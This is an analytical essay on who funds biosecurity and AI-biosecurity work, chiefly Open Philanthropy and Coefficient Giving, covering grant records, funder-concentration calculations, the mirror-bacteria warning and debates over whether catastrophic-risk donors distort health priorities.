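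The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has grown a great deal with funding from the same donor, Open Philanthropy. *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense — General Support* lists grants of nearly $3 million in 2020, $1.35 million in 2021, $5.2 million over two years from 2022 and $4.6 million over two years from 2025. The latest grant averages $2.3 million a year, four times what the whole panel needed in 2015.

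### Universities and technical nonprofits

Apart from Johns Hopkins, universities mostly received small grants for particular projects. Good Ventures lists $450,000 for Brown's Pandemic Center and $264,000 for the MIT Media Lab, both dated March 2025. The MIT grant supports one research group, Sculpting Evolution. Grants of this size are trivial to a university but could pay several salaries in a laboratory. University accounts seldom show how much a single group depends on one donor.

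SecureBio, founded in 2022, works on both AI and pathogen detection. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme has published four grants to it. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.42 million over three years for research on the risks of advanced biotechnology, and $570,000 went to a project on early warning of outbreaks. *SecureBio — General Support* records $4 million over three years from November 2024. The most recent grant, from February 2025, was $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy expected to use the money to scale up its sequencing.

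The published grants to Blueprint Biosecurity are much smaller, at $50,000 in 2023 and $900,000 in October 2024. They are a poor guide to its present role, because Coefficient Giving has since given it money to pass on to others.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has a wider mix of funders for its biosecurity programme. It has long received money from Open Philanthropy, and in 2026 Sentinel Bio reported supporting its work on AI-biosecurity policy. The company OpenAI is also paying NTI for an international system for sharing information about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. Without comparable figures for all three funders, it is impossible to say which matters most to the programme.

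### Paying for people

Some grants go directly to individuals. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals — Work and Study Support* records about $540,000 in December 2021, and its *Biosecurity Fellowships* records about $520,000 in January 2023. A larger round of about $2.26 million, which Good Ventures describes as flexible support, was for early-career people interested in global catastrophic biological risks.

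The total is only $3.3 million, but it leaves out most of the spending on careers. Besides the Council on Strategic Risks' fellowships, Open Philanthropy paid $286,000 for a policy fellowship at the University of Maryland and about $87,000 for health security scholars at Johns Hopkins.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is far larger, with $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles American tax filings. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund another $100,000. Horizon places specialists in both AI and biotechnology, and the filings don't divide the money between them. It accepts no government or corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs, so it depends entirely on philanthropy.

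### Why the same grant can have several amounts

Different records list Open Philanthropy's biosecurity gift to RAND as $10 million, $14 million and $16.5 million. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy's page listed $14 million, with no note of any change.

Open Philanthropy most likely increased the gift and replaced the old amount, as it has done with other grants. An older copy of a SecureBio page lists the early-warning grant at $340,000. Open Philanthropy later raised the figure to $570,000 and added a note that the amount had changed in October 2024. The Bipartisan Commission's February 2020 award also combines two grants, and Open Philanthropy revised the total that October.

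If RAND's gift grew in the same way, the current figure is $16.5 million, but this is an inference, and the $14 million figure is better documented. The choice of figure makes little difference to RAND's overall total, which is $52 million using the lowest figure and $58.5 million using the highest.

When Open Philanthropy adds money to a grant, it keeps the original award date, so the addition can look like spending from an earlier year. Anyone who uses the database to total grants by year will therefore get slightly different answers depending on when they check it.

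Other discrepancies have no obvious explanation. Good Ventures lists a grant of $2.17 million to Global Shield, an advocacy group, but Open Philanthropy lists it as $2.32 million. Another of the legal entities that pay Open Philanthropy's grants may have paid the $150,000 difference.

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity page showed the same figures in June 2026 as in a March copy kept in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, so even the biosecurity page's overall count is not a live total.

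### Measuring concentration

The effective number of funders makes it possible to compare organizations with different mixes of donors. Let s_i be the share of an organization's income that comes from funder i. Squaring each share and adding the results gives

H = s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²

and the effective number of funders is 1/H. H is also the chance that two dollars drawn at random from the organization's income came from the same funder.

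If an organization's four funders give equally, each has a share of 0.25. H is then 4 × 0.0625, or 0.25, and the effective number of funders is four. If one gives 85% and the others 5% each, H rises to 0.73 and the effective number falls to about 1.4. The organization still has four funders, but losing the largest would put it in serious trouble.

SecureBio is a useful example because its funding changed sharply in 2026, when SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation. Its four published grants from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme come to $9.42 million. With only these two funders, the total is $26.62 million, and the calculation is:

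- Open Philanthropy's share: 9.42 / 26.62 = 0.35
- OpenAI Foundation's share: 17.2 / 26.62 = 0.65
- H = 0.35² + 0.65² ≈ 0.54
- Effective number of funders = 1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.8

By the same method, SecureBio had exactly one funder before the new grant and now has close to two, although the new donor is nearly twice as large as the existing one.

The calculation leaves out other donors. Kindora's *SECUREBIO INC* lists six smaller ones from tax filings, which together gave about $720,000 and include Founders Pledge and two donor-advised fund providers. Including them raises the effective number of donors only from 1.84 to 1.94. AI companies also pay SecureBio to evaluate their models. Those fees could matter more, but their size is unknown.

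Adding up grants from different years can make an organization look much more diversified than its current budget is. Open Philanthropy's grants began in about 2022 and some were meant to last three years, while SecureBio described its plans for the OpenAI Foundation's money as work for the next year. If SecureBio spends all $17.2 million in that year, along with one-third of its $4 million in general support, and its older project grants have run out, the OpenAI Foundation's share is 93% and the effective number falls to about 1.2.

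A total for the whole organization can also mislead. SecureBio can spend the OpenAI Foundation's grant only on detection, so the team that evaluates AI models has a different set of funders. That team would need a separate calculation, but SecureBio has not published the figures needed for one.

### Donors that tax filings do not name

American tax filings can reveal grants that a donor's own pages miss, but they don't give a full list of donors. The public copy of a charity's filing generally omits its donors' names, so the sites that compile these records rely on the filings of the nonprofits that made the grants. Gifts that come directly from individuals or companies don't appear. The filings also don't show who gave through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity that a donor pays into and later recommends grants from. The filing names the charity as the giver, so one large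 donor using three such charities looks like three unrelated funders.

Blueprint Biosecurity may get much more of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna than its grant records show. Grantable's *Blueprint Biosecurity* records $1.6 million in grants in 2024, of which Good Ventures gave $50,000, or 3%. But Open Philanthropy lists a $900,000 grant to Blueprint in October of that year. The filings also show $915,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds. Coefficient Giving pays some of its grants through such funds, so this is quite possibly the same money. In that case, Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about 60% of Blueprint's recorded grants.

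Horizon's filings also don't identify some of the original donors. It received large sums through National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage money for other people. The table below compares two extreme assumptions: that every name in the filings is a separate donor, and that Moskovitz and Tuna gave all the donor-advised money.

| | Horizon, 2022–2024 | Blueprint, 2024 |
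|---|---|---|
| Recorded grants | $30.1 million | $1.6 million |
| Share from donor-advised funds | 59% | 73% |
| Largest-funder share if all are separate | 39% | 58% |
| Effective number if all are separate | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Largest-funder share if Moskovitz and Tuna are behind them all | 98% | 77% |
| Effective number if Moskovitz and Tuna are behind them all | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Neither extreme is likely. For example, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends Horizon to the adviser's donors, some of whom may well give through these accounts. But the range for Horizon is so wide that the filings don't show whether it has several substantial donors or only one.

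Dividing a donor's gift by the recipient's income for the same year is also unreliable. Good Ventures reported paying Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, but Cause IQ, another site that compiles filings, lists Horizon's total contributions for that year as $3.9 million. A nonprofit often records a grant when the donor promises it, while the donor may record it when it pays. Horizon may have recorded this gift in a different year, which would explain why the gift appears to be three times Horizon's total contributions.

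The sites that compile filings add errors of their own. Kindora lists $3 million in foundation grants for SecureBio, but the donors it names account for less than a quarter of that, and Good Ventures is not among them. It also puts SecureBio's programme spending at 7,964% of its budget. Kindora lists a single Founders Pledge grant of $342,000 and Cause IQ lists one of $548,000, though these may be separate gifts from different years.

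Regranting hides the final recipients of the money. Open Philanthropy gave $4.9 million to the Good Forever Foundation to distribute among biosecurity projects. The database names the foundation but not the projects, so a small group could depend on Open Philanthropy's money without appearing in its records.

### Do a few donors fund most of the field?

People often say that Coefficient Giving and a few similar donors fund most organizations in AI-biosecurity, which is probably true in the sense that most have received some money from them. The July 2026 newsletter lists ten organizations, apart from the grantmakers, that contributed news to that issue or the one before. Published records show that at least five of them have received money from Coefficient Giving: SecureBio, Blueprint, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund.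 Sentinel Bio has supported at least one more, IBBIS. But the sample is small and biased toward groups on good terms with Coefficient Giving, since all ten chose to write for a newsletter to which it also contributes.

For young nonprofits, limited evidence supports the stronger claim that these donors supply most of the organizations' income. SecureBio had revenue of $7.3 million in 2024, according to Kindora, and Open Philanthropy awarded it a three-year, $4 million grant for general support that November. If SecureBio recorded the full grant in 2024, that grant alone made up 55% of the year's revenue. SecureBio's revenue exceeded its spending by $3 million, as one would expect if it had recorded a large grant early.

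Blueprint probably got most of its recorded grants from the same source, but its 2024 accounts don't reflect a normal year. Lucidodata lists revenue of $1.8 million and expenses of $3.1 million, so Blueprint must have covered much of its spending from earlier savings or other funds.

The claim is clearly wrong for RAND. Coefficient Giving's gifts of $56 million over about two and a half years come to roughly $22 million a year, or 5% of the $446 million operating budget that Impala lists for 2024. Most of RAND's money comes from the federal government. InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation* puts its 2022 revenue at $356 million, including $62 million from the defence secretary's office and other national security agencies and $56 million from the health department and related agencies. RAND as a whole could absorb the loss of Coefficient Giving's support without much difficulty.

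The part of RAND that works on AI and biology might find losing its largest funder much harder than RAND as a whole would. RAND uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients, and AI-enabled pandemics fit that description well. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists gifts to that RAND centre of $6 million from Open Philanthropy and about $1 million from Jaan Tallinn. The centre may also have government contracts, so these gifts don't show what share of its funding comes from its largest funder. But that share could be many times the 5% for RAND as a whole, and the jobs that depend on it are in the centre.

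Even a respected institution with government contracts can come to depend on one donor. The Johns Hopkins centre, for example, expected about two-thirds of its budget to come from Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. Sentinel Bio now also funds some of the AI-biosecurity policy work at the centre and at RAND, which gives both another source of support, but it did not publish the amounts in its update.

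Nobody appears to have published a survey of each funder's share of the whole field, and the shares would depend heavily on what the field includes. Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Organizations* estimates that the groups it covers have received more than $90 million from Coefficient Giving. CEPI, the vaccine coalition, has raised more than $760 million, mainly to prepare for natural epidemics. Coefficient Giving is a minor donor if the field includes vaccines, but probably the largest if it includes only independent groups working on deliberate attacks and AI.

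Another major gap in grant databases and nonprofit tax filings is what AI companies pay their own staff to test models and build safeguards against biological misuse. Coefficient Giving could therefore be the main funder of independent AI-biosecurity work but fund a much smaller share of all AI-biosecurity work.

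## The case for a few large donors with a long view

People who defend the current pattern of funding usually begin by explaining why others are unlikely to pay. Companies have little to gain from preventing a pandemic. A government that spends money on prevention has less for things voters would notice this year, and its ministers will probably have left office before a pandemic arrives, if one ever does. Health donors who count the deaths they avert have malaria and other current causes of death to address. Founders Pledge concludes that private donors have to pay for defences against the worst cases.

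Some critics agree that biosecurity needs more money. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh quotes Alexander Titus, a member of a US national commission on biotechnology, complaining that the country spends billions on missile defence but doesn't invest in biosecurity "in the same way". Titus still wants the money to go to measurable threats. Biosecurity as a whole could be underfunded even if extreme scenarios don't deserve more of the money.

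Defenders can answer that an event with a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive would kill 800,000 people a year on average, not far below the toll from lead poisoning. Zadeh connects Coefficient Giving's interest in such events to longtermism, the idea that people who may live thousands or millions of years from now matter too. Counting those people makes the case much stronger, but it can stand without them. Its weak point is the probability, because one in 10,000 is only an illustration and nobody has a reliable figure.

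In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, made the same point as Tuna about philanthropy's freedom from voters and shareholders. He argued that this freedom lets donors support ideas that take decades to produce results, or that only a specialist would recognize as important, and that when they do, "they're doing what they do best".

Karnofsky also wanted few people involved in each decision, because a compromise among many people is usually defensible but rarely exceptional. His ideal grant goes to an unusual person, with few or no conditions, on the advice of a trusted specialist. That specialist should know what other funders support, and so can look for gaps. Scattered donors might each assume that someone else is funding a subject. A single donor can also act quickly, as Coefficient Giving did in 2026.

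This is a good argument for having few decision-makers within each donor, but a weaker one for having few donors. Karnofsky himself preferred a world where individuals pursue their own ideas, and the better ideas gain support over time, to one where everyone agrees in advance. Ten independent donors, each run by one or two well-informed people, would be closer to that world than one dominant donor.

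### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky called his approach "hits-based giving". He expected a few enormous successes to account for most of the good a donor does, and was willing to fund projects "more than 90% likely to fail".

In his example, a $1 million grant would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. Another of the same size has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The risky grant also prevents 500 deaths in expectation (0.1 × 5,000), so he considers the two equally good. If it could prevent 20,000 deaths, it would be worth four times as much as the safe one, even though it would fail nine times out of ten.

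The approach suits donors large enough to make many such grants. If the grants succeed or fail independently, a donor who can afford only two has an 81% chance of achieving nothing, while one who makes 30 has about a 4% chance.

Karnofsky's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that famous successes may mislead, because people forget the failures.

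In his example, failure also does no harm, but a biosecurity project can draw attention to a weakness that an attacker then exploits. If the risky grant also had a 5% chance of causing 10,000 deaths, its expected value would fall to zero. Karnofsky advised grantmakers to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the best, but he didn't want them to wait for strong evidence or expert agreement. He accepted that outsiders would often think Open Philanthropy overconfident and ill-informed, and that they might sometimes be right. It is therefore hard to judge such a donor by any one grant, and its defenders need to point to some big successes.

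### Mirror bacteria

The best example in biosecurity is probably the warning about mirror bacteria. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the mirror images of both. Immune receptors recognize invaders by shape, so they might not respond properly to it. The viruses that kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either, and it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. Nobody can build one yet. James Smith, who runs a nonprofit working on the danger, told 80,000 Hours that most synthetic biologists who work on the question think it would take 10 to 30 years.

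According to Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out the danger of mirror life in 1992, but few synthetic biologists took it seriously. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation and liked the idea of making mirror bacteria. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, later recalled, "There was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room."

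The foundation awarded two grants that year towards building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Zadeh puts the total at around $4 million. Public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

Open Philanthropy had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity team had suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life. The more Esvelt read about immunology and microbial growth, the more he worried. In February 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping he had missed something. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to look for a flaw in his reasoning, and none of them found one.

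Relman then worked with the chemist Jack Szostak and others who tried to argue that mirror life was not so dangerous. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had shared the National Science Foundation money. She gradually changed her mind, and told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised the risk herself. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first assumed the body could make antibodies against any shape. He became concerned when he looked at the earlier steps that lead to antibodies, because they also depend on handed receptors. Glass changed his mind in early 2024, after a visit from Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist on Open Philanthropy's staff.

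In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first and that some had long hoped to see mirror bacteria created. They now thought that nobody should make the bacteria unless compelling evidence of safety emerged, and asked funders to say that they would not support such work. They also recommended preventing the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but wanted no new restrictions on simpler mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

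Open Philanthropy "helped to support this work", according to the announcement *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*. Along with the Sloan, Packard and Moore foundations and the businessman Patrick Collison, it also funded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that Smith now runs. The announcement didn't give amounts, and none of the 24 biosecurity grants that Open Philanthropy listed for 2023 to early 2025 has mirror biology in its title, so it is hard to say how much this success cost.

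The donor contributed more than money. Wagstaff left its staff in 2024 to set up and lead the new fund, then returned in January 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *James Wagstaff*. But some of the scientists took part without the donor's money. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a page from JCVI, where Glass works, says that neither the institute nor the staff involved received funding for the research.

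The warning had a considerable effect. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and Sloan and other large philanthropies said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. According to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing. The US National Academies held a workshop on the subject at the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund's request.

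### Would it have happened anyway?

The scientists whose work was relevant to mirror life were in separate fields, and nobody was responsible for connecting them. Chemists didn't know how far synthetic biologists had got with artificial cells, and biologists didn't know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. While the main public funders were paying people to make progress towards mirror life, Open Philanthropy paid someone to investigate whether it was dangerous, and waited five years for a public result.

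Still, the warning might have come later without the donor. Relman says the danger was almost entirely theoretical 20 years ago, so scientists had less reason to examine it. As the technology improved, an immunologist would quite likely have noticed the problem. Esvelt was already worried about genetic technologies that spread by themselves, and might have found other funding. The donor probably brought the warning forward by some years, which matters a good deal if it gives governments time to act before laboratories and companies have a stake in the research.

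The case is better evidence for patience than for quick decisions by a few people. The warning persuaded so many scientists because specialists from several disciplines had spent months trying to refute it. The case is also little evidence of how well the donor understands AI. Smith thinks AI could speed up the creation of mirror bacteria, but probably less than it would help create other biological threats, because making mirror bacteria takes so much trial and error in a laboratory.

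The warning counts as a hit only if the danger is real. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones. At the National Academies workshop, some speakers wanted research to narrow the disagreement among experts, and one view was that it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk.

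If the sceptics are right, the campaign may hold back useful research for little benefit. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, hopes to make a mirror ribosome, a protein-building machine that could produce new drugs. Some of the people who raised the alarm would stop research just short of making one. Even so, the warning could have been reasonable given what was known in 2024, because a mirror bacterium that spread through the environment would be impossible to recall.

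### Neglect or disagreement

A cause can have few donors because nobody else has looked at it, or because others have looked and were unconvinced. Karnofsky warned that a grantmaker who finds an unfunded project may have found one that another funder turned down "for good reasons".

Mirror life looks more like a case of neglect. Several funders outside effective altruism supported the work after scientists made the case to them. RAND used its own resources for *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), which is some evidence that interest has spread beyond the first donor. That evidence is limited, though, because RAND's own resources include unrestricted gifts, and it has received general support from Good Ventures. One of the guide's five authors, Matthew Nicotra, had also signed the 2024 warning.

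The neglect argument is harder to make for catastrophic biological risk as a whole. Open Philanthropy had been publishing its reasons for more than a decade, so other large donors have had time to consider them. Defenders can reply that knowing about a danger doesn't change who gains from preventing it. It is also plausible that some donors stay away because they think Coefficient Giving already has the subject covered, in which case its presence is part of the reason so few other large donors fund the work.

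### When the main donor is wrong

A donor that coordinates a field can also spread its own mistakes through that field. If one large donor funds ten projects and makes a wrong assumption about how an attack would happen, all ten may fail for the same reason, whereas ten small donors who each misjudge a project may make unrelated errors.

Karnofsky's example can show the difference. Suppose that a field has ten grants, each with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths:

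| How the grants are related | Expected deaths prevented | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail independently | 5,000 | 35% |
| They share an assumption with a 50% chance of being true; each has a 20% chance of success if it is, and none if it isn't | 5,000 | 55% |
| They all succeed or all fail together | 5,000 | 90% |

Every row has the same expected value, so the differences between rows don't matter to a donor who looks only at that number, but they should matter a lot to a society that needs at least one of its defences to work. If Coefficient Giving was wrong to make pathogen detection a lower priority, for example, the mistake could affect several organizations at the same time.

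Defenders can draw a good reply from the mirror-life case itself. Public funders in the United States, China and Germany all supported mirror biology, and having three funders didn't prevent the oversight. Donors who rely on the same experts can easily share a blind spot. General support also helps, because it lets grantees pursue ideas that the donor's staff doubt. Karnofsky asked grantmakers to disclose personal connections, seek out the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without ties to the applicant.

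But he was unwilling to go much further. Many of the people whose advice he valued most were friends from effective altruism, and he thought that excluding them would make Open Philanthropy miss some of its best opportunities. So he accepted a risk of groupthink. That may be reasonable for one donor among many, but it is more dangerous when much of a field depends on the donor.

The same difficulty affects the effort to check the mirror-life warning. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants to scientists who can find out how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, according to BBC Science Focus. Open Philanthropy has also funded the centre. The experiments could still prove Open Philanthropy wrong, but a funder with no connection to it would be better suited to supporting them.

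### What the two sides expect

If the neglect argument is right, a large cut in Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget would leave much of the work on worst cases unfunded for years, because no one else would have a new reason to fund it. Critics who think the donor has drawn researchers away from more important questions expect that many would return to those questions after such a cut, with little loss to public safety.

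Defenders also expect funders with no ties to Coefficient Giving to take up its projects once early results are public, while critics expect most of the money to keep coming from people who already share its outlook. Mirror life research offers a fairly direct test of these predictions. Adamala and colleagues suggested studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules, which doesn't require building a mirror bacterium, and a government science agency could fund this work.

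## The case that catastrophic-risk donors crowd out other health priorities

In 2019 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Filippa Lentzos's article *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* Lentzos is a biologist and social scientist at King's College London. According to her biography from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, she also coordinates non-governmental organizations' work on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons.

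Lentzos described biosecurity as covering a range of dangers, from natural disease through laboratory accidents and reckless research to deliberate attacks. She thought global catastrophes were among the least likely of these. Yet Open Philanthropy was spending heavily on that small part of the range, and its grants were taking up much of the field's experienced research capacity. She warned that this funding "may irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking, scope of inquiry, and policy responses".

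She also objected to how the donor had gained its influence. It made large grants to a few recipients of its own choosing, and no electorate could hold it to account. It had also become powerful in international biosecurity policy faster than academics could study its work. The article gave few examples of actual harm, so it is better read as a warning than as a finding.

Two years earlier, she had made a similar complaint about Bill Gates, the world's best-known health donor. In *Ignore Bill Gates*, Lentzos (2017) criticized him for warning that terrorists could kill 30 million people with a disease such as smallpox. She argued that terrorists prefer weapons that already work, and that even a basic biological attack takes more skill than people assume. She thought the real danger came from states and the groups they sponsor, because new techniques might let them build weapons that are more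 precise and harder to trace. She wanted governments to modernize the convention, get better at investigating suspected attacks and be more open about their own biodefence work.

Lentzos's main cause was arms control, and she didn't want the money to go to clinics and vaccines either. Open Philanthropy has funded some arms control work. It gave NTI $7.8 million over three years for several purposes, including strengthening the international regime against biological weapons.

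### Replies from effective altruists

Members of the effective altruism movement debated the 2019 article on their online forum, and some partly agreed with it. The person who started the discussion had become more convinced, after talking to biosecurity researchers, that a single funder could change a field's direction. The researchers welcomed the new money but were wary of how suddenly it had changed which projects were easy to fund. The person who started the discussion suggested that Open Philanthropy pay for an outside study of its own effects.

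A professional adviser to philanthropists was more critical of Lentzos. The adviser thought she was treating the field's resources as fixed, when she could have asked Open Philanthropy to fund ordinary biosecurity as well. Other funders steer researchers too, and governments tend to steer them towards problems that matter before the next election. The adviser also saw a tension in describing researchers as both highly talented and easily swayed by a rich donor. Perhaps the researchers had read Open Philanthropy's reasoning and found it convincing.

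That may be true of some of them. But a researcher who hears a good argument and receives a grant at about the same time may not know which mattered more, and an outsider can't tell.

Others on the forum asked why Lentzos considered a global catastrophe so unlikely. Much of the dispute depends on how likely one is, and forecasts differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists put the chance of an engineered pathogen causing human extinction by 2100 at about 1%. Superforecasters, who have good records of predicting more ordinary events, put it at about 0.01%.

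With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen, spread over the rest of the century, comes to about a million expected deaths a year, as many as lead poisoning causes. A 0.01% chance comes to about 10,000 a year, which would make the risk a small problem by the standards of global health. Counting disasters short of extinction or future generations would raise both figures. But someone who trusts the superforecasters can reasonably think Open Philanthropy chose badly, even if they accept its method of comparing causes.

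### The mainstream health position

Most people who work on epidemics are employed to deal with natural ones, which are certain to keep happening. Outbreaks tend to get out of control for familiar reasons: a clinic doesn't recognize the first cases, no laboratory nearby can test for the disease, or a hospital runs out of staff. These failures are just as damaging if somebody released the pathogen on purpose, so money spent fixing them helps in either case.

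The World Health Organization (WHO) wrote this view into its International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country and define disease as illness "irrespective of origin or source". The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. CEPI, a vaccine coalition whose founders include the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust (a British medical research charity), started with three natural diseases: MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah, Inside Philanthropy reported. A team that has learned to make a vaccine quickly against one virus can use much of that knowledge against another.

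Public health may also discourage attackers. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, argued in Defense One that America's poor response to measles is weakening its ability to deter biological attacks, because deaths from a preventable disease show an enemy how badly the country would cope with a biological weapon. Batalis is also cautious about how many people would want to use one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet its deadliest modern bioweapon attack is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. But it adds that AI could make the rare person who does try more likely to succeed.

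This position is strongest for health workers and general-purpose laboratories, which are useful in almost any outbreak. It is weaker for vaccines against particular diseases, because an attacker could choose a pathogen nobody has prepared for. Some health researchers also doubt the emphasis on vaccines. MacIntyre (2019) argued in *The risk of selective investment in downstream pandemic planning* that investment had gone into diagnostics, drugs and vaccines, and that more was needed to prevent epidemics or limit them early.

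### Small in health, large in policy research

Health budgets are far larger than what catastrophic-risk donors spend on biology. Bill Gates announced in 2025 that his foundation would spend about $200 billion before closing in 2045. WHO's member states approved a main budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 together. Coefficient Giving made a little over $150 million in biosecurity grants between January and September 2026.

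Figures for biosecurity alone are much rougher. A researcher working under contract to Open Philanthropy spent about 40 hours in 2024 trying to estimate what foundations give, using a broad definition that included vaccines, influenza and drug-resistant infections. Wellcome gave about $370 million a year, Gates about $330 million, CEPI about $180 million and Open Philanthropy $30 million. Open Philanthropy and three smaller catastrophic-risk donors together gave less than 4% of the total of about $1.2 billion. The researcher thought the overall figures could be wrong by a factor of two or three, partly because some of CEPI's money comes from Gates.

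Coefficient Giving's grants have grown fivefold since then. If every other foundation's spending stayed the same, its share of the total would now be about 12%:

| Compared with | Amount per year | $150 million as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Health spending worldwide | about $9.8 trillion | 0.002% |
| US government biosecurity spending (2023) | about $24 billion | 0.6% |
| Gates Foundation's planned spending | about $10 billion | 1.5% |
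| WHO's main budget | $2.1 billion | 7% |
| Foundations' biosecurity grants | about $1.3 billion | 12% |

In smaller fields, however, the same researcher thought, with low confidence, that donors linked to effective altruism dominated funding for far-UVC and synthesis screening. They probably also supplied most of the philanthropic money for biosecurity policy work. This fits the Johns Hopkins centre's heavy reliance on Open Philanthropy after 2017.

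Coefficient Giving is therefore far too small to crowd out vaccine development, but it could crowd out other subjects at the dozen or so policy institutes where Lentzos and her colleagues work or look for collaborators.

### Whether money has moved

Money granted to biosecurity can't be spent on other health work. If GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for roughly $5,000, then $150 million could prevent about 30,000 deaths. To match that in expectation, the same sum spent on biosecurity would have to lower the chance of a disaster that kills everyone alive by about one in 270,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody can check whether a grant has achieved it.

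Coefficient Giving does spend heavily on health, though. According to Reid, it and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 through 2028. That averages $1.5 billion a year, roughly ten times the biosecurity grants it made in the first nine months of 2026. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), an Open Philanthropy programme officer said that the biosecurity work was meant to benefit the long-term future and that other programmes did more to help people now. If Coefficient Giving closed its biosecurity fund, the money might well go to AI safety rather than health care.

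There is no sign that Gates, Wellcome or any government has cut its health spending because Open Philanthropy was funding biosecurity. The largest recent loss came from a political decision by the United States, which suspended most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, that July. This took billions of dollars a year from programmes that included disease control. Coefficient Giving's whole biosecurity budget would replace only a small part of that money.

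The cuts strengthen the critics' case in one respect. Catastrophic-risk donors choose causes partly because others neglect them, and ordinary outbreak work in poor countries is more neglected now than it was in 2024. A clinic that has lost its laboratory technician may do more with an extra dollar than it could before. At least one adviser in this group, Founders Pledge, has responded by advertising a Rapid Response Fund for urgent gaps left by the suspension of aid.

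Donors' lobbying could also later draw government money away from other health priorities. Coefficient Giving wants governments to stockpile respirators, and Snyder-Beattie has compared the cost with missile defence. If a respirator cost $10 and lasted 20 years, protecting one person would cost 50 cents a year. Protecting everyone in the United States would cost about $170 million a year, while missile defence costs about $10 billion. But the American health department runs the national medical stockpile, so the respirators would probably compete for money with vaccines and drugs rather than missile defence.

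### Whether people have moved

Biosecurity has few experienced researchers, and training more takes years, so a donor can leave other work short of people even when it increases total funding. The forum discussion of Lentzos's article includes a second-hand report that Open Philanthropy's grants had led some established researchers to switch to catastrophic risks. The researchers who complained about this considered these risks a valid concern, but not one that should overwhelm everything else. They spoke in private and the report gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how common the switch was.

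Open Philanthropy meant its 2017 grant to the Johns Hopkins centre to support general work on health security and public health preparedness as well as a new initiative on catastrophic risks. The centre planned to spend about a third of its enlarged budget of $8 million a year on catastrophic risks. That would leave about $5.3 million a year for everything else, which is what the whole centre had spent before, so the plan would not require cuts to the centre's existing work.

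Open Philanthropy's share of the new budget left only about $2.7 million a year for other funders to provide, roughly half of the centre's previous income. The grant therefore seems to have replaced some existing money as well as increasing the total. Much of the centre's ordinary health work now depended on a donor that was mainly interested in other work.

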